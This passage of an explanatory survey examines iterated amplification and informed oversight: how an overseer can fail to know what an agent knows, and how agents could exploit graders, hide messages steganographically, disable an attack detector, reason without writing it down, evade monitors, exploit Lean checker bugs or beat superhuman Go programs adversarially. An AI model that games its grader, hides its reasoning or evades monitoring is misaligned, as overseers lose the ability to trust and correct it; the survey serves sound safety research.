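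Christiano's proposed remedy, reliability amplification, combines copies so that they correct one another. If each copy is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority answer of three copies is right about 90% of the time, and of five copies about 94%. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which voting does not correct.

Richard Möhn, an independent researcher with funding from Christiano, planned to add failures to the overseer in the 2018 experiments and see when repeated rounds made the failure rate rise or fall. The first trials used a tiny model on easy tasks, and most results either confirmed what Möhn already expected or were useless because of mistakes in the setup. In one encouraging result, the agent learned to be more reliable than the overseer that trained it.

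A likely explanation is that random mistakes are hard to imitate. If an overseer gets one answer in ten wrong, but in no consistent way, a model that learns the pattern will leave out most of the mistakes. The model will learn a consistent mistake, because it is part of the pattern. Möhn's result is good news for reliability, but it also means the agent had overtaken its overseer in this respect.

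Möhn left AI alignment research in 2020, when the plan to repeat the work with approval instead of imitation was still in its early stages. This gap matters because a mistake in a rating can reward the agent for a bad answer, whereas a random mistake in an answer that the agent copies is just noise.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* says that imitation loses details and that 100 rounds of it would be worrying, but that imitation mainly serves to get the new agent started. Most of the assurance comes from training each new agent on the overseer's ratings across a wide range of tasks, and from making it answer questions about its own reasoning. In effect, every round repeats the training that made the first agent safe, so the losses need not multiply.

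Simple arithmetic supports the reply. Suppose each round introduces a 1% fault and the overseer's training then removes half of all the faults present. The total left after each round never rises above about 1%. But the overseer can only remove faults that it recognises. If a tenth of each new fault is invisible to it, 0.1% accumulates every round, and after 100 rounds the agent has lost about 10% of its reliability.

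Christiano hoped to make up for this by also making the agent cautious about whether it is being helpful, so that it asks its overseer when it is unsure. He expected an agent with enough of this caution to want more of it, so training would tend to strengthen it from round to round. The FAQ treats this expectation as an intuition and reports that Christiano would be far more pessimistic about the whole approach if it proved false.

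### Whether a copy can keep learning

Imitation may also fail to pass on the ability to keep learning, as Byrnes argues in *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). Suppose a language model watches another program learn the video game Breakout, from its first random moves through a million rounds of practice. The other program improves by changing its weights, the adjustable numbers inside its network. Developers then freeze the language model's weights and ask it to continue in the same way. Byrnes predicts that it will play like the program it watched but will not improve beyond what it saw, because to do so its fixed network would have to reproduce the effect of millions of changes to a different network.

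Byrnes makes the same point about people. A model may imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying a branch of mathematics. But it can't imitate how Joe changes during that month well enough to extend those changes over years of work in a field missing from its training data.

Some readers thought that a model could get round this by writing notes to itself as it worked. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which a model that has never seen linear algebra is given a textbook on it. He argued that each sentence depends on ideas from earlier ones, and the model starts from the same weights for every word it produces, so it would understand its own notes no better than the textbook. Nobody had run that experiment. One reader replied that training could teach a model to write explanations suited to itself, and that AI research might not require learning new ideas so deeply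 on the job.

Another reader offered a small counterexample, a network that learned to copy a standard rule for choosing between gambling machines with unknown payouts. In training, the network saw only 50 choices at a time, but it kept learning successfully up to the hundredth choice. The task is far simpler than anything Byrnes had in mind, but the result shows that a network can copy a simple learning rule and keep using it for longer than its training examples lasted. Byrnes proposed a stricter test, in which the examples end before the teacher has finished improving, to see whether the imitator continues to improve.

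Iterated amplification changes the agent's weights every round, so it does not depend on a frozen agent. In *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes nevertheless doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful new concepts and train them into themselves, and gives this as one reason against iterated amplification. When a reader pointed to a new system that made mathematical progress in roughly this way, Byrnes replied that it relied on a program that checks proofs, but left the matter open. An overseer of ordinary work has no such program to check whether its new ideas are right.

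The same difference appears in current methods for keeping models up to date. *Learning, Fast and Slow* describes a system that makes quick changes to the text a model works from and slower changes to the model's weights. It needed as little as a third of the training examples that reinforcement learning alone required, and it learned the next task more easily. The system learns from feedback on the model's own attempts, so it doesn't contradict Byrnes's claim about imitation.

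### How much distilled models keep

Imitation can pass on much of a teacher's skill. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and six smaller student models trained on about 800,000 examples of its output. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, R1, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 79.8%. The student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 28.9%. Christiano's worry about model capacity shows up in the smallest student, but a student about a twentieth of R1's size scored only 7.2 percentage points lower than R1.

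DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning without a teacher, and it scored 47.0%. For a model of that size, copying a stronger reasoner worked far better than discovering the same methods alone. This fits Byrnes's distinction, since R1 acquired much of its skill through reinforcement learning and the students copied the result.

These students still write out long chains of reasoning, whereas iterated amplification requires the agent to answer at once what the overseer took a long time to work out. In 2024, researchers at Meta trained a model to give the final answers of slower methods without the intermediate steps. This worked for several methods, including one that judges an answer by splitting the evaluation into parts, which is encouraging for training a fast judge. It failed for mathematical problems that need step-by-step reasoning.

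Students may also copy the look of careful thought without learning when to use it. Researchers compared the length of reasoning by R1 and its six students with the time people took on six kinds of reasoning problem. R1's reasoning length tracked the time people took, but the students' did not. Each student seemed to multiply the length of its original model's answers by a fixed factor, whether the question was easy or hard. If copies of such a student joined the next overseer, they would spend extra effort on every answer they checked, whether or not the answer needed it.

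## Why the overseer must know what the agent knows

An overseer can be far more capable than an agent overall and still know less than the agent about the output it has to rate. jessicat describes this problem using two AI systems, a strong overseer B and a weaker agent A. A produces an output y, whose true value is U(y), and receives a reward B(y). B's goal is for A to maximise U(y), but training pushes A only to maximise B(y).

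The two aims coincide if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, meaning that A cannot predict B's mistakes. For any output A might produce, its best guess of the reward then equals its best guess of the true value: E_A[B(y)] = E_A[U(y)], where E_A is A's expectation. B may still be wrong quite often. A teacher who occasionally misreads a word at random will give some essays the wrong mark, but students can't use those errors to get better marks, as they could by inventing quotations if the teacher never checked them.

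jessicat argued that B's estimates will often fall short of this standard, even if B is smarter, because A may think of things while choosing y that B never thinks of.

### Outputs that are easier to produce than to check

Suppose an agent, A, has to fill in some of the empty squares of a very large Sudoku that has many solutions. The answer is good if the squares belong to some complete solution. A solves the puzzle and hands over part of the result. The overseer, B, can solve the puzzle faster than A, but most of B's solutions differ from A's, so they do not show whether A's squares are right. If only one solution in a million agrees with A's squares, and B finds a hundred solutions at random, B has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a match. B could start from A's squares and try to complete them, but on a large puzzle that may take far longer than solving it from scratch. B therefore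 has to give the same rating to a real partial solution and to plausible numbers that belong to no solution, so A has no reason to solve the puzzle.

The gap in knowledge is easier to measure with a one-way function, which is quick to calculate but practically impossible to run backwards. SHA-256, a widely used example, turns any input into 256 binary digits that look random. Call it O, and suppose that an output is good if it equals O(111x) for some string x of 100 binary digits. The agent, A, can pick any x, put 111 in front of it and calculate the result almost instantly. The overseer, B, sees only the 256 digits. To find out where they came from, B would have to search about 10^30 possible values of x. At a trillion tries a second, that would take about 40 billion years, so no realistic advantage in intelligence would let B close the gap.

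In both examples, A can prove that its output is good. In the Sudoku example, it can give B the complete Sudoku so that B can check every row, column and box, and in the other it can give B x so that B can calculate O(111x) and compare. B only has to withhold the reward from any answer that comes without a proof.

This remedy fails if B's goal is reversed, so that a good output is a string that does not equal O(111x) for any short x. An honest A picks 256 digits at random. A dishonest A picks a short x and outputs O(111x), which looks just as random. The short proof that this string is bad is x itself, but only A has it, and A would lose the reward by revealing it. An honest A has no short proof that its string is good, because it would have to rule out every possible x.

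Steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking files, has the same structure. Suppose B wants cat pictures without hidden messages but cannot tell which pictures have them. B has to rate all the pictures alike, so it either rewards A for hiding messages or fails to reward A for leaving them out. The forged letter in the history essay is a more familiar case. The student's practice copies would prove the forgery, but there is no such simple proof that a genuine letter is genuine.

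jessicat considered making A choose its string in a provably random way, for example by using the digits of a public lottery draw. That would work for random strings, but jessicat doubted that it would extend to very different problems. A transport plan or a piece of software is not a random choice. Someone commenting on the article added that realistic outputs have many arguments for and against them, so the overseer's difficulty is to get hold of the arguments against.

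### How an overseer that starts ahead falls behind

Christiano's early example of the problem was plagiarism. An agent has to write an original story and copies one from a little-known book. The overseer may be better read and a better critic, but to detect the copying, it might have to search every book the agent could have used, while the agent already knows which one it copied.

An overseer that starts with everything the agent knows can still miss something the agent works out later. Suppose both have the same information about a company's computer network, and the agent spends an hour planning how to defend it. During that hour, the agent realises that one small change would silence the alarm that reports break-ins. The overseer then examines the plan for ten hours but never thinks about the alarm, so it has thought for longer than the agent and still lacks a fact the agent knows. Training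 also teaches the agent patterns that the overseer may have missed, even with access to the same data. Christiano therefore did not think general ability was enough, and wanted the overseer to know each fact the agent had picked up.

Informed oversight requires that the overseer can find out everything the agent knows about how good an output is. This is much stricter than requiring a better judge. A team of a hundred copies will probably find an arithmetic error that one copy overlooked, but it has no practical chance of finding x.

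Dai asked whether the problem would go away if the agent learned by imitation. An overseer that demonstrates a decision generally understands why it works, so the agent would have nothing to gain from the overseer's blind spots. Christiano agreed that imitation removes this part of the problem, but he thought the overseer would still need informed oversight to detect an agent that had developed aims of its own and behaved well only during training. He also doubted that developers who gave up training on ratings could stay competitive.

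### Whether to approve what the overseer does not understand

Dai also asked why the overseer could not give a low rating to any action it does not understand. That would limit the agent to the overseer's level, but amplification could raise that level later.

Christiano answered that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that people probably depend on such actions a great deal. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. An overseer that rejects these actions must do without them until agents are capable enough to explain them. By then, the best available actions will work for reasons that are even harder to discover. Christiano gave the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an incomprehensible argument about physics. People can approve the design and see whether it turns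 out well, or they can keep refusing such proposals and permanently give up much of what the AI could do.

The AI that Byrnes imagined, which plans new nanotechnology using concepts that no human has today, would put its overseer in this position at almost every step. An overseer that approved only what it understood would have to reject the whole project. Copies of the agent might have the concepts, but the person who has to combine their answers would not.

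Approving whatever has worked in the past is dangerous in a different way. Suppose someone wants an AI to protect a computer system and rewards it whenever there seems to have been no attack. The AI looks for actions that will lead the person to conclude that no attack happened. If a real defence stops 90% of attacks, but disabling the detector makes it look as if there are none, training favours disabling the detector. Christiano noted that an AI rewarded for acquiring resources could similarly convince its owner that they had resources they did not have.

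Dai suggested that the overseer could see for itself that an action had good results, even if it couldn't explain them. Christiano replied that this brings back the original problem, because an action may look good to the overseer when the agent knows why it wasn't.

Dai was not fully satisfied, because people run the same risk when they decide for themselves. Someone with an imperfect attack detector might try several defences, one of which happens to fool the detector, and then use that one everywhere. Christiano had already accepted that a person could be unlucky in this way. He had also accepted that a person could run a powerful search for actions that seem to work, as training an agent on ratings does, and he found such a search frightening for the same reason.

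Rating actions in advance, as approval-direction requires, does not fully solve the problem. An overseer who has never seen the results of a particular action may still approve it because similar actions went well. Christiano thought that an overseer needs this kind of reasoning and that the risk comes with it.

### Making the agent show its reasons

One way to inform the overseer is to show it the agent's thoughts along with the output. If B could see how A arrived at its string, it would see x. jessicat's reservation was that B would have to understand something about how A's mind works, and that a general solution should assume as little as possible about that. B could also see the thoughts without understanding them. Christiano pointed out that someone watching the bits cross a network connection learns almost nothing despite seeing everything, and that harmless-looking traffic can do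 a lot of damage.

Another option is to reward the agent for explanations. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders discussed a version that Christiano had raised, in which the agent chooses an action and an explanation together. The agent's reward is the overseer's rating of the action plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. Saunders saw a problem with this when a good explanation would lower the rating.

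The plagiarised story is an example of how this can go wrong, using invented numbers. The overseer gives the copied story 9 if it thinks the story is original and 2 if it learns where the story came from. The agent's own story gets 7, and its explanation earns 1 because there is little to reveal.

| What the agent does | Overseer's rating | Total if naming the source earns 5 | Total if naming the source earns 10 |
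|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a story and says nothing | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Copies a story and names the source | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| Writes and explains its own story | 7 | 8 | 8 |

With the smaller reward for confessing, the agent does best by copying in secret, and with the larger one it does best by copying a story so that it has something to confess. No reward of any size makes writing its own story the best choice. The same reward also favours actions that are easy to explain. If an unusual bridge design rates 8 and its explanation earns 1, while an ordinary design rates 6 and its textbook explanation earns 4, the agent will choose the ordinary bridge.

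The agent that explains an action also chooses it. Christiano observed that an overseer sometimes needs help to see why an action is bad, and that following this idea through leads to debate, in which a second AI has a reason to point out the first one's faults. He added that it was still unclear whether debate works. Long arguments can contain errors that neither side can find. An agent may also know something only through complicated patterns in its training data and have no argument to offer for it, so explanations can't reveal everything it knows.

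*Paul's research agenda FAQ* compares the overseer to a tax auditor who questions a company about its smallest expenses. The agent has to justify its actions in as much detail as the overseer wants, and random audits cover both the actions and the justifications. But a tax auditor can check the company's answers against bank records, while an overseer that can't see inside the agent can only check the agent's answers against one another.

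Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* extends the reasoning behind random audits to outputs that the overseer can hardly ever recognise as bad. Any chance of detection above zero is enough if the penalty is large enough. Saunders took the principle from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who held that less certain punishments must be more severe. In the reversed one-way function, B could guess a few values of x and test them.

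Suppose B can try only one in a trillion of the possible values. If a dishonest string earns a reward of 1, the penalty has to be more than about a trillion to outweigh it. An agent that understood the rule and calculated its expected reward would choose honestly. An agent that learns only from its own results might produce a billion dishonest strings in training and still have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever receiving the penalty, so it would most likely learn to be dishonest.

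### Universality

Christiano later tried to define an informed overseer precisely in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). The central idea is a system that is better informed than any particular simpler computation. The definition treats the overseer and the agent differently because the agent may know something and not admit it.

The overseer's beliefs are whatever it answers when asked. The agent's beliefs include anything that an observer could attribute to it by any reasonable method. The observer might take the agent's answers at face value, or assume that a chess-playing agent is trying to win and work out what it must believe about the position. If a program outputs 1 for a number and would have output 0 if the number were not prime, the observer might conclude that the program knows the number is prime. A method is unreasonable if the method, rather than the agent, works out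 the answer. Shah's example was a program that answers "yes" to every question. It answers "yes" when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but it does not know that the theorem is true.

The next step is to compare the two sets of beliefs. Let E¹[X] be the overseer's estimate of a quantity X, let E² stand for the agent's estimates, and let E be the expectation of someone who is deciding whom to trust. The overseer's beliefs dominate the agent's if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

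E[X | Φ(E¹, E²)] = E[E¹[X] | Φ(E¹, E²)]

If the overseer dominates the agent, the observer's best estimate of X is what the observer expects the overseer to believe, even after learning what the agent believes. Suppose X is 1 if a bridge is safe and 0 if it is not. The observer learns that the overseer puts the chance that the bridge is safe at 70% and the agent puts it at 95%. The observer's estimate is then 70%. An observer who moved even slightly towards 95% would be assuming that the agent had noticed something the overseer had missed.

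No single overseer can dominate every possible agent, because some agent will always be more sophisticated. Christiano therefore wrote A[C] for an overseer matched to a particular computation C, where A now stands for the overseer, not jessicat's agent. A[C] should need only slightly more power than C and may be able to use C as a hint, for instance by examining the agent's training data and internal workings. The method for building these overseers is ascription universal if A[C] dominates C for every C.

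In Christiano's simple case, an agent proposes a design for a computer with a backdoor that would let an attacker take control of it. If the backdoor would work, a universal overseer also knows about it and can reject the design. In the reversed one-way function example, the overseer would have to get x from the agent's computation, since it could never find x by searching.

With such an overseer, the efficient-estimate condition no longer depends on luck. Suppose the overseer rewards each action y with its own estimate of the value, E¹[U(y)], and the agent picks y₁ over y₂ because y₁ has the higher reward. Using U(y₁) − U(y₂) as the quantity X gives

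E[U(y₁) − U(y₂) | Φ] = E[E¹[U(y₁) − U(y₂)] | Φ] > 0

where Φ now includes the fact that the overseer prefers y₁. The observer also expects y₁ to be better, and learning what the agent believed would not change that. Shah found this the most convincing use of universality, because the whole difficulty of informed oversight seemed to be that the overseer lacks the agent's knowledge.

The result concerns what the observer should expect, so the agent could still trick the overseer. For example, the agent might make an assumption that the overseer considers silly and turn out to be right. Whether an overseer is universal also depends on who the observer is. An overseer can't be universal from Alice's point of view unless it knows everything Alice knows, so engineers at a company might trust their system for good reasons while its users, who have different beliefs, do not. Christiano considered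 this dependence a weakness of his definition and hoped that a better one would remove it.

One commenter, who had shown a similar result for preferences, objected that nobody can deduce an agent's beliefs from its outputs alone. Christiano's definition doesn't require finding the one correct set of beliefs, because the overseer has to do at least as well as every reasonable interpretation. But he admitted that "reasonable" was the least precise part of the definition.

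The definition also doesn't show that such an overseer can exist. The overseer is most likely to know what the agent knows when the agent reasons in familiar steps. If an agent deduces its answers from a few assumptions, the overseer can follow the same deductions and come to believe the assumptions because they explain the training data well.

Christiano was much more worried about programs that work without anyone knowing why. He imagined one that predicts whether the stock market will rise by filling in a large table of numbers. Each row corresponds to a different property of the world, but the program contains no labels. If the predictions keep coming true, the rest of the table probably contains accurate beliefs too. An overseer could easily learn that the predictions are good, but to dominate the program, it would also have to work out what each row refers to and when to trust it. Christiano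 hoped that finding the labels would not be much harder than finding the program, but he called this speculative.

A good record can also mislead an overseer, because a program might tell the truth for years to earn trust that it intends to abuse later. Hubinger described a case in which training searches for ways to betray people and stores the results in the agent like entries in a table. The finished agent would then do no searching, and an observer might not attribute any plan to it. The overseer would have to know whatever the whole training process knew. Christiano didn't think that any of the practical overseers he listed, including versions of amplification and debate, would be universal without additional mechanisms.

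### How much of a model's reasoning people can read

Any practical overseer of this kind needs to see some of what happens inside the agent. The chain of thought, the text many language models write while working through a problem, is currently the easiest thing to examine. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended monitoring this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They warned that the method misses some misbehaviour and that developers could easily lose the ability to use it through the way they build their models.

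The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a broader property, monitorability, as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Informed oversight demands more. A monitor can do its job by noticing that an agent is breaking a rule, but an informed overseer must also know about a subtle weakness in a plan that breaks no rules.

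Monitoring has become harder even by the weaker standard. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes from tests of new models that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

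One of those properties is that models have to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. The Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reported AISI's finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems earlier models had solved this way would take the student about six minutes. When a model does that much reasoning without writing it down, an overseer can read everything it writes and still not learn how it got its answer.

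Models have also gained more control over what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that the leading models had little such control, and treated that as reassuring. By December, AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out particular content when instructed to, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested models only with explicit instructions, so its results do not show how often models leave content out without being told to.

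Ordinary progress is partly why models' written reasoning can become harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two rough indicators: how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control the reasoning it writes. Models that had become better at predicting text in their initial training could do more without written reasoning, and some changes to their architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase their control. The researchers expected models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they became more intelligent. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collected further evidence of the link with text prediction and urged every leading developer to publish its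 own figures.

This is a problem for keeping an overseer informed by showing it the agent's thoughts, because the agents that most need oversight will probably write down the smallest share of their thinking. The overseer then has to rely more on the agent's actions, and AISI found that recent models were also better at evading a monitor that could see only actions.

Developers can train models to write reasoning that is easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its output, as measured by mutual information. The method was tested on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor for different reasons, and it improved monitoring in all of them. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

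The method resembles rewarding explanations, which Saunders discussed, and has a similar limit: it rewards reasoning that shows what the output will be, but that reasoning may not show whether the output is good. In the Sudoku example, a chain of thought that listed the squares A was about to fill in would let B predict the output perfectly without knowing whether A had ever solved the puzzle.

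## Whether copies of an agent can recognise its exploits

Even if the overseer knows everything the agent knows, it still has to notice when an output is an exploit, and its helpers are copies of the system that produced the output. The usual reason for optimism is that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Anyone can confirm by hand that 89 × 97 is 8,633, but finding 89 and 97 from 8,633 takes much longer. If transport plans and scientific papers work the same way, an overseer could judge work it could not have produced, and would need little or no lead over the agent.

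### The best case for checking

Mathematics comes closest to this ideal. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, each step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step, though it could not have found any of the proofs itself.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, since 1859. The proof was about 17 million lines long. A day later, the communities around Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) on the Lean community blog.

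Compiling the code and preparing it for the checkers took most of that day. Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes and another in just over three. Rubinstein (2026) separately confirmed the result in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. A group at Anthropic then used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, and all six checkers that Rubinstein ran on the new version accepted it.

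An overseer with a proof checker such as Lean can reward an agent far more capable than itself. But the checker only confirms that the code proves the theorem it states, and somebody still has to check that this is the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician who works with Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean is wrong, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless because it makes the statement false, so nobody can prove it. But a mistake that made the statement too easy would let an agent pass the check without proving Fermat's theorem.

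A formal statement can differ greatly from what was intended. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, about 290 of them with Lean code. The Xena blog found that for around 38 of those, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI had never said that it did. Another AI system proved the classification of finite simple groups, whose Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. The blogger had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked all those definitions. The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case, because experts had already vetted a short statement of it in Mathlib.

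The checker can also contain bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that Lean's users had long relied on running several independent checkers, in the hope that no two would share a bug. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar discovered that a malicious program could make Lean's kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. One of the independent checkers did not have that bug, but it had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). Developers have since fixed both bugs. Using different checkers protects against accidental errors, but an attacker who knows a bug in each can write a proof that exploits them all.

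Kumar used the kernel's bug to produce a bogus proof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* noted that everyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could see that it was a cheat, but bet that within a year a false proof would get past both AI and human reviewers. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean's bugs unless someone had asked it to. In response to the risk, he wrote a checker with a proof that it can never accept a false proof, and the Lean community used it on the Riemann hypothesis.

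A successful check does not explain the proof either, and people knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true before they could follow the reasons. Two days after the release, Rubinstein's draft explanation in ordinary mathematical language was 265 pages long and still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove.

### An agent that looks for the grader's mistakes

Few of an agent's outputs come with a precise statement that a kernel can check. Someone has to judge a budget or a news summary, and Turner argued in 2022 that this gives the agent an advantage missing from the multiplication example, where nobody designs the factors to fool the person who multiplies them. An agent that wants a high rating and knows how its overseer rates things can choose outputs for their effect on the overseer.

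Turner imagined a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. One version of the son values hard work, while another wants only to do whatever his mother would rate as hard work. At first the two behave alike. The mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and without realising it she rates a day more highly if her son spends time near him. As the second son gets cleverer, he notices this and works a little less so that he can be near the gym more often. Eventually he works out that writing a certain string of symbols on a blackboard and tilting his head by 63 degrees would make his mother's rating 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The first son can also make mistakes about what counts as hard work, but he has no reason to look for them.

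The story is an example of a statistical effect called the optimizer's curse. When someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, that estimate is probably too high, and the error tends to grow with the number of options. If all the options are equally good and the overseer's ratings have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best-rated of ten options will be overrated by about 1.5 points on average, the best of a thousand by 3.2 and the best of a million by 4.9.

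With errors of this kind, a stronger overseer can keep up with a wider search. Going from ten options to a million roughly triples the overrating, so an overseer with ratings four times as accurate would more than make up for it. But Turner was worried about rare outputs that the overseer rates absurdly highly, like the symbols on the blackboard. An overseer could be four times as accurate on ordinary essays and still overrate such outputs.

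Turner did not see why it would help to make the agent and the grader more capable together, as iterated amplification does. He suspected that a human-level grader would already be vulnerable to a human-level agent, and saw no reason for this to change as both became smarter and the agent learned exactly how the grader worked. Adding more graders would not remove the agent's incentive to search for mistakes. He was about 95% confident that developers would not train a grader that is secure against an agent of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident that they would fail even if the grader were reasonably smarter.

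The second estimate does more damage to the case for amplification, because copies are supposed to provide a reasonably smarter grader. Turner's objection applies only to agents that aim to get high ratings, which includes approval-directed agents unless they have only a few simple actions to choose from. An agent that learned from ratings might come to care about something else, as the first son cares about hard work. Turner thought developers should try to build this kind of agent.

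Shah accepted that an agent which searches for highly rated plans will find the grader's errors if it can. But he pointed out that the grader only has to be robust enough that this particular agent can't exploit any of its errors, so it doesn't have to be perfect.

Shah also argued that giving an agent good values directly carries a similar risk. Suppose developers want an AI to value diamonds and reward it whenever it seems to have produced some. If they once reward it for a picture of diamonds that they mistake for real ones, it may learn to value pictures of diamonds. If they reward it for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, it may fill the universe with quartz. The agent then pursues the wrong thing as effectively as the second son pursues his mother's rating. Shah thought it was unclear which design would go wrong less often, and said that even developers who instilled values directly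 would need something like amplified oversight to notice when the agent had learned slightly wrong ones.

Turner replied that values don't have to be exactly right. People love their mothers in slightly different ways from day to day without disaster, whereas one badly overrated plan is enough to ruin an agent that searches for the highest rating. Shah answered that the harm comes from the agent pursuing whatever it values as hard as it can, so small errors in its values matter too. Both agreed that training with amplification or debate would probably produce agents that have their own goals rather than agents that care about ratings. If so, Turner's argument applies less to what such an agent will want after training than to what the overseer might reward during it.

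Turner's percentages are personal estimates, and neither he nor Shah had measured how much smarter a grader must be to withstand an agent.

### Exploits that the agent never thought of

An agent can learn to fool its overseer without intending to. Christiano's main hope for protecting the overseer was that it would be smarter than an agent trying to attack it and could see some of the agent's thinking. Dai objected that the agent's thoughts may contain no attack for the overseer to find.

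Suppose an overseer has an undiscovered quirk that makes it overrate any safety report containing a certain rare phrase. The agent uses the phrase by chance while thinking about something unrelated, and gets an unusually high rating. Training makes the phrase more likely, and after thousands of rounds it appears in every report. An overseer that read all of the agent's thoughts would find only thoughts about safety, because the training process found the weak spot by adjusting the agent towards whatever earned more reward.

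Hubinger agreed that this was a real concern and suggested that the overseer should study how the agent developed as well as how it thinks now. Suppose training needs at least r steps to develop such an exploit. Fewer than r steps after a given version of the agent, an overseer made from copies of that version examines every version since then for signs that an exploit is forming. If it finds any, developers go back to the version before the problem started and train again. Hubinger also thought the training process would be much less intelligent than the agent and would change it slowly, so there should always be an earlier version whose copies could supervise the current one.

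Dai was not convinced, arguing that a simple process with far more computing power than the agent could eventually find every weakness, even if each one took a long time. Dai also argued that future training methods might be smarter and might make sudden jumps, and that the overseer is itself weak in the first rounds, so even a moderately clever training process could outdo it. When Dai asked what looking for signs of an exploit would involve in practice, Hubinger said this was the hard part and still a very open question.

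Hubinger and Dai turned out to be discussing different systems. Hubinger was thinking of an agent that learns its answers by imitation and is overseen only to make sure it is honest about its reasoning. Dai was thinking of an agent that learns its answers from the overseer's ratings, as Christiano and Ought planned. Dai was much more optimistic about Hubinger's version, because there are far fewer ratings for training to exploit.

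### Weak programs that beat superhuman ones

Go provides a rare test of whether a weaker program can exploit a stronger one. The best Go programs play far better than any human and search many moves ahead, so they are a reasonable stand-in for an overseer that is smarter than the agent and thinks for longer. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes how researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against KataGo.

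The winning program had learned to lead KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudged, without becoming better at Go than KataGo. The same trick worked against two other strong Go programs that the winning program had not trained against. Letting KataGo search further made the attack harder, but the attack was still possible at ten million steps of search, far more than KataGo needs to beat any human.

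FAR.AI's researchers chose Go because they expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit. Withstanding an opponent is the whole purpose of a Go program, but only one of many things developers want from a language model. The researchers acknowledged that the result might not carry over to other tasks. The attacker also had the advantage of practising against a fixed program, whereas iterated amplification strengthens the overseer every round.

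Attempts to repair Go programs suggest that regular updates may not be enough to protect them. In 2024, Tseng and colleagues tried training a program on positions designed to expose its weakness, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and replacing the type of neural network it used. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers.

This supports Turner's claim that greater ability does not make a grader secure, though an agent in training faces a different task from a program built only to attack. FAR.AI's researchers thought that many proposals for aligning AI would fail if the main system could exploit the systems that help to train it. They personally estimated a 20% chance of solving the problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance of solving it afterwards, and a 35% chance that nobody ever solves it.

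They rated imitation-based amplification as less risky than training on ratings, because a copy trying to answer a question well has a reason to avoid subquestions likely to confuse other copies. But they also noted that a system is unusually well placed to exploit its own copies, since it may know its own weaknesses. A misleading answer deep in the tree of questions can also mislead the copies above it.

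### When every copy makes the same mistake

Reliability amplification works best when the copies make different mistakes. If five judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong as often as a single judge.

Real judges will be somewhere in between. If the five judges reason identically in half of all cases and independently in the other half, the majority is wrong about 13% of the time. Using a thousand judges would remove nearly all errors in the independent cases but none in the others, so the overall error rate would not fall below 10%.

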